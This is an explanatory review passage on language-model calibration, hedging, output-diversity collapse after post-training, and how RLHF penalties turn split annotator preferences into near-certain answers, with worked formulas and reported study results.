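Neither side in this debate would always turn a 60–40 vote into 60% confidence. Elga would first ask how likely the voters were to be right, and Kelly would also ask what the evidence supports. Elga accepts that 99 genuine, independent peers should outweigh one person's assessment. But on a settled factual question, annotators recruited from the general public are rarely peers of the people who have studied it.

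### Why ordinary calibration error fails on disputed items

A developer may still want a model that reports vote shares accurately, but the usual measure of calibration is a poor test of that. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show why in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using an imaginary classifier they call an oracle. For every item in part of the ChaosNLI dataset, the oracle gives the exact vote shares of the 100 annotators. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But because people often disagree, its average confidence is only about 75%, which gives it an expected calibration error of 0.25.

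RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier, matched the majority vote on 74% of the items and had a calibration error of 0.14. The usual measure therefore ranks it above an oracle, a classifier whose percentages exactly match the share of votes for each answer. A model could beat the oracle's score only by overstating how much people agree.

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with the votes on each item. Suppose that annotators split 60–40 and a model gives 90% and 10%:

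- The entropy error is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes. Here it is 0.47 − 0.97 = −0.50 bits, and the negative sign shows that the model is too decisive.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts the answers in the same order as the annotators. The model passes on this item.
- The distribution error is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. Here it is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.30.

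They used these measures to check temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence that divides all of a classifier's scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. It cut RoBERTa's ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Temperature scaling reduced the worst errors but made some predictions that were almost exactly right less accurate. In a more recent test on emotion labels, Inoshita and Ueno found that temperature scaling had opposite effects on calibration against majority labels and closeness to the votes.

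Baan and colleagues estimated how well a model could realistically do by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item and using each answer's share of those votes as a prediction. These predictions had far smaller errors than RoBERTa's, with or without temperature scaling. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so the gap is weak evidence about current models, but the comparison is worth repeating.

These measures test how well a model's percentages fit people's votes, so they suit the joke but not the vaccine question. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one population's votes aren't universally correct, and that a single crowd may contain groups with quite different views.

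### Four things a percentage could track

A percentage is hard to interpret, or to check, unless the reader knows what it refers to. The table compares four possibilities.

| What the percentage tracks | What "60%" means | How to check it | Questions it suits | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 60% of a named group would give this answer | Ask more of the group | Whether a joke is offensive, what the public thinks about abortion | Popular misconceptions |
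| Expert opinion | 60% of people who study the question accept this answer | Survey the experts | The minimum wage and other questions with mixed, technical evidence | Value questions, and errors that a whole field shares |
| Later resolution | Of the claims given 60%, about 60% turn out true | Wait and keep score | Weather, elections, results of planned studies | Questions that no event will settle |
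| The model's own consistency | The model gives a compatible answer in 60% of repeated attempts | Ask the model again | Obscure facts, where varying answers suggest guessing | Errors that the model makes every time |

A percentage can be calibrated in the ordinary sense only if the question has an answer to check it against, either now or later. Developers can sometimes turn part of a contested question into one that has such an answer. "Does a moderate minimum wage reduce employment?" may never have an agreed answer, but a model could estimate the chance that a planned study of the next increase will find a large effect. A reasonable starting point would be 29%, the share of published studies that found medium or large effects.

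Describing expert opinion often takes more than one number. On the Chicago panel, "uncertain" was the most common answer about a $15 minimum wage. If a chatbot said only that 52% of those who took a side expected substantial job losses, users wouldn't learn that so many of the experts were uncertain.

A vote share is also a fact about the world, so a model can be confident or unsure about it. If a model says "I'm 90% sure that between 55% and 65% of American adults find abortion acceptable," a poll could confirm or refute that the share is in that range. The model can therefore be calibrated about public opinion on abortion without giving a probability that abortion is acceptable.

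### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Because RLVR never penalises a guess, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the problem, answers, considers how uncertain it is, and states a confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

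R = c − (q − c)²

The Brier score is subtracted from the reward. A right answer given with 90% confidence gets 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence gets −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence gets −0.01. A right answer gets less if the model is needlessly unsure, which gives the model some reason not to hedge or abstain on everything.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

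p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then gets p² on average, which is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would cause a similar problem, even with the point for correctness, because a logarithmic penalty can grow without limit. An honest answer would then have to be about 65% likely to be right to earn more than a deliberate error.

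Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often had too little information. They tested the trained model on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

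| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question it was trained on, with little loss of accuracy. The improvement came mainly from the reward. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

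In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, co-lead author Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. The table supports this except on the similar question sets, where calibration error fell, probably because accuracy rose so much.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When asked the same question repeatedly, the RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, so its confidences added up to more than 100%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested only one small model, but researchers are still developing the approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same Brier reward and adds the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

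### When the "correct" answer is a random vote

RLCR needs an answer to check against, and a contested question doesn't have one. A developer could instead treat one randomly chosen vote as the correct answer each time, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did with classifiers. If 60% of annotators call a comment toxic, the answer "toxic" matches the vote with probability 0.6. Stating 60% confidence then earns an average reward of 0.6² = 0.36, while stating 100% earns 0.36 − 0.4² = 0.20, so the model learns to state 60%.

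That is a good result for the comment, but on a popular misconception the same reward is higher for the false answer. The table shows the average reward when 60% of annotators believe something false, for each choice of what the developer treats as correct.

| Model's answer and confidence | Random vote | Majority label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| False answer, 60% | 0.36 | 0.84 | −0.36 |
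| True answer, 40% | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| True answer, 100% | −0.20 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

With random votes, the model scores highest by giving the false answer with 60% confidence, and lowest by giving the true answer with certainty. Majority labels are worse, because they reward complete confidence in the misconception. Even when most people are right, random votes penalise certainty. With the 73 to 27 split in KFF's poll, the correct answer scores 0.53 at 73% confidence and only 0.46 at 100%.

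The proof that RLCR produces calibrated confidence holds in these cases. It guarantees calibration to whatever the developer checks answers against, so a model trained against randomly drawn votes learns to predict votes. Damani and colleagues trained only on questions with known answers, so these figures come from the formula rather than an experiment.

A single confidence figure also leaves out much of the disagreement when there are more than two answers. On one ChaosNLI item, 34 annotators said a statement was definitely correct, 34 said it was definitely incorrect, and 32 said neither. A model trained on randomly drawn votes would pick one of the tied answers and state 34%, without revealing that the remaining votes were split almost evenly between the other two. A simpler approach would be to ask the model what share of a named group would choose each answer, score that estimate against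 the votes, and keep RLCR for questions that evidence can settle.

### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

People rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they mostly judge its confidence from its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how well that works. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

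The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference was too small to help a reader much. Wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the key detail made wrong answers more common but didn't significantly increase how often the models hedged them.

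The 75.3% figure may be somewhat too high. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely, which probably discouraged hedging, and they didn't count "likely" as a hedge. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely", but a plain statement can mislead people just as well. *MRI-Eval* (2026) found an even weaker link between hedging and errors. In 5,460 answers from four models to questions about MRI physics and scanners, hedging predicted errors no better than chance for any model.

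### Matching hedges to a model's consistency

A model that gives a different answer each time is probably guessing, and its wording could warn the user. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to do this with a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It needs no correct answers:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
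2. For each answer, another model checks what share of the other nine don't contradict it.
3. A table based on how people interpret such words converts that share into a hedge. For example, 40–55% becomes "possible", 55–70% becomes "likely", and anything above 90% becomes "certain".
4. The researchers add the hedge to the answer, either within the sentence or at the end, and fine-tune the model on the results.

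Eikema and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They scored how closely the confidence of each model's wording matched the consistency of its answers, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The original models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55 to 0.59. The trained models scored 0.71 to 0.79 with hedges written into the sentence. For the largest model, the share of correct answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set.

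Some of the new answers are odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the largest model originally named Bruce Beresford without hedging. After training, it answered that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. That is a fair warning that the model lacks the answer, but "I don't know" would be clearer.

Hedges also have to mean the right thing to the reader, and models can choose them badly even when they are given the probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose from fixed phrases such as "very likely" and "about as likely as not". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases didn't reliably get stronger as the probabilities rose. Most of the models were small, although the test included GPT-5.4. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning avoids part of this problem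 by using a fixed table to choose the hedges in its training data.

The method's main limitation is that it measures consistency rather than correctness. If a model repeats the same misconception in all ten attempts, the method trains it to present the misconception as certain. The method could also mislead people about contested questions. Suppose a model answers in nine attempts out of ten that a moderate minimum wage reduces employment. Each of those answers agrees with eight of the other nine, so the method labels it "very likely". The remaining answer, that it doesn't reduce employment, contradicts all the others, so the method labels it "impossible", although many economists hold that view.

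## Why language models can describe a split of opinion but not sample from it

Eikema and colleagues inferred a model's confidence from how consistently it answered a question. Asking a model the same survey question many times can also show whether its answers vary as people's do. Most chatbots tested so far give far less varied answers than people, even when they can say fairly accurately how people are split.

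### One survey question asked two ways

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a survey question about how likely a woman is to lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. A researcher could ask a model to choose an answer, repeat the request 100 times and count the results, which gives the sampled distribution. The researcher could instead ask the model once what percentage of American adults would choose each answer, which gives the stated distribution.

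The table uses invented figures to show how far apart the two can be. The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps. Baan and colleagues used the same measure.

| | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Very unlikely | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 20% | 40% | 25% | 15% | |
| Sampled distribution | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |
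| Stated distribution | 15% | 45% | 25% | 15% | 0.05 |

The stated distribution is more useful to someone who asks only once. Even if the model sampled perfectly, this person would see one answer, with no sign that most people would choose a different one.

The sampled distribution matters when researchers use a model to simulate survey respondents, because each simulated answer is a separate draw. It also matters when a chatbot serves millions of people, since a model that always takes the same side on the minimum wage pushes them all toward that side. But varying the answers at random is a poor remedy, because the answer each user gets would depend on luck. A model that faithfully sampled American opinion would also tell about one user in four that MMR vaccines cause autism. Telling every user how opinion divides and what the evidence shows avoids both problems.

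### The same answer fifty times

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. They gave the model a one-sentence persona stating someone's race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked it to answer as that person on a five-point scale. For 20 of the questions, they repeated the request 50 times with each of five personas. In 57 of these 100 pairs of persona and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. The mean entropy of the answers was 9% of the maximum.

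Six traits describe many people who disagree with one another, so a model that gives much the same answer each time it plays a persona may be missing that disagreement. But a real person would also repeat themselves, so the comparison with Pew's results is stronger evidence. When Jang and colleagues collected one answer from each of 100 personas, the average error was 0.46. When they asked GPT-4o once for the percentages, the error was 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each Pew question didn't help. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

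Another test required no knowledge of public opinion. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The instruction changed which answer the model gave but didn't make its answers vary. When it was told to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it answered 1 every time.

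The fault lies in the model's probabilities, not in the random draw that follows. Under the softmax formula, the odds of A against B are

e^((z_A − z_B) / T)

where z_A and z_B are the scores for the two answers and T is the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly as it rises. GPT-4o's scores were 14.75 apart on the 70–30 task, which at a temperature of 1 means odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Bringing the odds down to 70 to 30 would take a temperature of 14.75 / ln(7/3), or about 17. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

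When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the percentages or for a list of 20 answers in one reply, its average error across five such targets was 0.03, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for eight ways of asking for one answer at a time. However, the prompt already contained the target, so the model only had to copy it. The Pew comparison is better evidence that the model has learned something about how opinion divides.

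Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the same problem to different degrees. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 attempts, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11%. The five models missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 sampling tests, but none missed by more than 0.05 when listing answers. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 suggests that severe collapse isn't inevitable, and stronger models have come out since.

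Whether a model does better by stating a distribution or by sampling from it also depends on its training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models predicted human behaviour better by stating a distribution, while models trained on data about human behaviour tended to do better by sampling. Centaur-70B, one of the models trained on such data, ranked second at sampling and last at stating.

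### Base models and assistants

If post-training causes the collapse, a base model, which has learned only to predict text, should sample opinion better than the assistant built from it. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested this on three such pairs of models, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. They ran each question for the public and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. To sample opinion, they had each model answer in its own words as an interviewee, and a second model matched the reply to one of the survey's four options. To get the stated distribution, they asked each model for percentages.

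They measured error with total variation distance, which treats all wrong answers alike, and Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale a wrong answer is from the right one. In the invented example above, a model that always answered "somewhat likely" would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.75, and one that always answered "very unlikely" would have 1.65. The total variation distances would be closer, at 0.60 and 0.85.

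| Model | Total variation, stated | Total variation, sampled | Wasserstein, stated | Wasserstein, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 | 0.492 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 | 0.422 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 | 0.605 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 | 0.603 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 | 0.460 | 0.443 |
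| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 | 0.347 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | Not tested | 0.267 | Not tested |
| Equal percentages for every answer | 0.271 | | 0.582 | |

The base models sampled better in every pair and on both measures. The two larger post-trained models stated percentages more accurately than their base models, while the two 7-billion-parameter models were about equally accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most accurate percentages.

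Even so, the base models' samples beat equal percentages in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance. They did so in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance, which suggests that their wrong answers were usually close to the right ones.

The base models' samples also understated differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, showing them at about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models' samples roughly doubled them. A researcher who simulated voters with a chatbot could therefore find more polarisation than exists. Some of the error may reflect real changes in opinion, because the survey dates from 2019 and the models learned from much later text.

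### Where the variety is lost

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through post-training, because its developers released a copy after each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version of the model reasons before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both go through fine-tuning on sample answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. A third version, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

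| Version | Change in fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7% | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because the example answers it was trained on came from only two other models. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, and it kept more variety at that stage even though its fine-tuning started from the Think model, which was already less varied. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety.

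Jang and colleagues found that sampling worsened more evenly across training stages in an earlier model, OLMo 2. Its average error in sampling from a specified distribution was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Further training doesn't always increase the error. Qwen2.5's error fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.17, after further training on computer code, but the error of its instruction-tuned version was much higher, at 0.54.

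Some of the loss of variety was desirable, because answers to a settled question should cluster narrowly around the right one. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that on one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from the model making fewer errors.

### How much prompting can restore

Raising the temperature barely helps. On 13 of the Pew questions, increasing GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 cut the error from 0.48 to 0.46. Switching off Think's reasoning made the model less accurate without restoring variety, which suggests that the loss of variety is in the model's weights.

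Changing how the question is presented helps more. Jang and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and varied the wording and layout for each persona, which cut the average error across all 100 questions from 0.46 to 0.36. Differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to those in Pew's data, so the extra variety wasn't just noise. Asking GPT-4o for percentages was still much more accurate.

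A prompt can also ask for a particular point of view. A model that gives one side by default but can still argue the other when asked has lost less than one that cannot. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied both problems by training models on only one side of cultural disagreements, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they stopped following instructions to answer from the other side. On most of the questions where this happened, they also failed to recognise which answer belonged to the other side.

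This second loss was reversible. Dierking and colleagues trained one of the models, Llama 3.1, to identify which answer fitted each side. Its success rate at both identifying and giving the requested answer rose from near zero to over 90%, while the answers it gave by default stayed largely the same. Because the original training was deliberately one-sided, the experiment shows what post-training can do, but it doesn't show how far commercial chatbots have lost this ability.

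### Training models to sample

Since prompting recovers only part of the variety, several teams have changed the training. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on 3,229 Pew questions, using as soft labels the percentage of each of 22 groups of Americans that chose each option. The prompt names a group, such as people living in the South, and training reduces the KL divergence between the distribution of the group's answers and the model's probabilities for the options. The model's answer is sampled from those probabilities, so this training changes the sampled distribution directly.

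The tests used OpinionQA topics that weren't in the training data, and the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094 on OpinionQA and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the General Social Survey. On OpinionQA, giving every answer the same percentage would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same respondents would score about 0.031, so a large error remained. The smallest model, Llama 2 7B, improved about as much for age groups missing from its training data as for those included.

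In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained three base models on individual answers from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, much as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained classifiers on single votes. On seven new datasets, the trained models matched the target distribution better than the base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. However, they generally did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability.

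Reinforcement learning offers a way to train an existing assistant, but the usual reward favours one best answer. In a group of answers that should split 60–40, no single answer is right or wrong. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, solve this by rewarding answers that are too rare in the group. For each prompt, the model produces 64 answers, and answer i gets the reward

A_i = 2 × (q(x_i) − p̂_−i(x_i))

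where q(x_i) is the target share for that answer and p̂_−i(x_i) is its share among the other answers in the group. Suppose the target is 60% yes and 40% no, and a group of ten answers has nine yeses and one no. Each yes gets 2 × (0.6 − 8/9) = −0.58, because eight of the other nine answers are also yes. The no gets 2 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.80. Training therefore makes "no" more likely.

Giving the whole group one score for its overall split wouldn't work. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so ten equal scores would all become zero.

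Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on prompts that gave a distribution and asked for one draw from it. Some prompts described coloured balls in an urn, and others gave a country's answers to an opinion question. Even a perfect sampler misses the target slightly in a limited number of draws, so they measured only the error beyond that. Training removed 80–92% of this excess error on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61–72% on book preferences, a task the model hadn't trained on. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 2.1 points.

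These gains are large, but the model is very small, and in most tests the prompt gave it the right percentages. When Arabi and colleagues left the percentages out of the new prompts, so that the model had to work them out from the urn's contents or the respondent's country, training still removed 56–69% of the excess error.

### Correcting stated percentages with survey data

Stated percentages can also be wrong, and a developer can correct them without retraining the model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used 92 questions from three surveys on science and health, American opinion, and values around the world. They fitted a regression that used a model's stated percentage for each answer to predict the share of people who had chosen it, then rescaled the predictions to add up to 100%. They tested the correction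 on questions they hadn't used to fit it.

Across 15 models, the correction raised agreement with the surveys by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale based on Wasserstein distance. Most of the gain came from correcting distributions sampled through repeated answers. For the main model in each of five families, the average score for these distributions rose from 64.0 to 84.6, while the average for distributions the model stated as percentages rose only from 80.1 to 85.1. One to ten survey results were often enough to fit the correction.

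The method needs so little data because the regression's only input is the model's percentage. It doesn't use the question or the answer, so two answers that the model puts at 20% get the same corrected figure. The regression can correct percentages that are generally too extreme, but it can't correct an underestimate of support for a particular policy. It can also make good estimates worse. Average agreement rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand.

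### Knowing how opinion divides

A model can give accurate percentages for public opinion without being unsure of anything. For example, it can be certain both that MMR vaccines don't cause autism and that about a quarter of Americans think they do. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) draws a related distinction between uncertainty in a model and the certainty people express in the judgements it analyses.

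Some training methods merge confidence with agreement. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes training a model to give the majority's label along with a confidence score that reflects how far annotators agreed. This is reasonable for judging the tone of a sentence, if users understand that the score measures agreement. Applied to KFF's poll, however, the method would teach a model the same false doubt about vaccines as a reward based on random votes would.

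Training a model to sample opinion creates a similar problem for methods that infer confidence from consistency. If a model reproduced the public's split on vaccines, its repeated answers would contradict each other, and a consistency check would wrongly count this as doubt about the evidence. Suh and colleagues' prompts avoid some of this confusion by naming the group whose answers the model should predict. If a developer trained a model on the same survey data without naming a group, the model could not distinguish requests for the public's answer from requests for the correct one.

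## How preference training removes doubt, and rewards that preserve it

Assistants give less varied opinions than the base models they are trained from, and the mathematics of RLHF partly explains why. Even if a reward model learns exactly what share of people prefer each of two answers, training an assistant on its scores can make the assistant choose the slightly more popular answer almost every time.

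### From 60% to 98%

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer answer A to a question about the minimum wage and 40% prefer answer B. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the split depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The gap that fits these votes is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. This stage loses no information, because anyone who knows the gap can calculate the 60%.

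The loss comes when reinforcement learning trains the assistant to earn high rewards. If reward were all that counted, the best policy (the assistant's probabilities for its possible answers) would be to give A every time, however small the gap. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, and x is the new probability of A, this equals a constant plus

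0.405x − β[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))]

The derivative is 0.405 − β ln(x/(1 − x)). Setting it to zero gives the odds of A against B under the best policy:

x / (1 − x) = e^(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds of A are 1.5 to 1, and the assistant gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 and prove that DPO has the same optimal policy.

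| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 73% | 73% | 88% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The collapse is useful on settled questions. If annotators split 73 to 27, as in KFF's vaccine poll, an assistant trained with β = 0.1 would almost never give the false answer.

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the votes exactly, that training reaches the best possible policy, that there are only two answers, and that the starting model is neutral between them. Real training often stops earlier, which leaves more variety. But many developers first replace the 60–40 vote with a majority label, which makes the collapse worse because training on these labels keeps widening the gap between the two answers. RLHF also can't be the whole explanation, since Karouzos and colleagues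 found that one model lost most of its variety while imitating sample answers, before any training on preferences.

### Biased starting models and extra answers

If the starting model isn't neutral, training multiplies its odds by those from the reward. Suppose it gives A only 10% of the time. Even with β = 1, the new odds of A are 1.5 × 1/9, so the assistant gives the majority's favourite just 14% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, found that such imbalances are common. When they drew two answers to the same prompt, the starting model often assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to be less likely. These imbalances are between particular wordings,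 though, and many wordings can express the same view.

Adding a third answer to a choice between two can change which one a reward model ranks first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose the choice is between answers A and B, and the third answer is a clumsy paraphrase of B. If 60% of annotators prefer A to both versions and everyone prefers B to its paraphrase, A scores 0.6 and B scores (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. B gets the highest reward, even though most annotators prefer A. Training on majority labels would rank A first, because A wins both of its comparisons.

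Borda scores also favour answers that few people object to over those that some love and others hate. On a contested question, the favoured answer could be a fair account of both sides or a bland response that avoids the subject.

### Changing the penalty

The KL penalty does two jobs, because KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π). The cross-entropy term keeps the assistant close to the starting model, and the entropy term rewards it for varying its answers. Slocum and colleagues give the two terms separate weights, β for cross-entropy and α for entropy, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. The odds of A against B become

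(starting odds)^(β/α) × 1.5^(1/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a starting model that gives A 10% of the time becomes a policy that gives it about 55% of the time, close to the annotators' 60%. The ordinary penalty produces 14% with a weight of 1 and 87% with a weight of 0.1.

When Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, though, the model performed best at a setting between the ordinary penalty and full proportionality. More entropy than that made its answers worse. They suggest the cause may be noise in the preference data, where raters disagreed 37% of the time. If many of those disagreements are random errors, giving extra weight to the majority removes some of them.

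Xiao and colleagues tried dropping the starting model from the objective and rewarding only entropy. In theory, this makes the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly, but it sometimes produced nonsense, including one reply that repeated the word "thank" over and over. They fixed this by restoring the ordinary penalty for answers to which the starting model assigned very low probability. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the average KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, so most of the mismatch remained.

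Both methods apply the same setting to every question, so they would also preserve popular mistakes on settled ones.

### What people disagree about when they compare answers

It would help if a reward model could identify the comparisons on which people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with two datasets that keep every annotator's vote. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them were indifferent or had only slight preferences. By this measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

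To find out why, the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded one or more causes for each. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer was better for a question about giving a gold or silver necklace. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of pairs, respectively, vague prompts that allowed several readings in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%.

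So most of this disagreement isn't about contested questions. The list of ten causes doesn't include moral or political disagreement, and the nearest categories concern whether and how a model should refuse a request. A reward model that learned to recognise these splits would mainly learn that people differ over formatting, such as the use of bullet points. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators sometimes have no stable preference, so a split vote may not reflect a difference of opinion.

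Standard reward models scored pairs of answers almost as decisively when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings on a five-point scale. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every vote separately made the scores less extreme but didn't help the models distinguish the pairs annotators disagreed on from those they agreed on.

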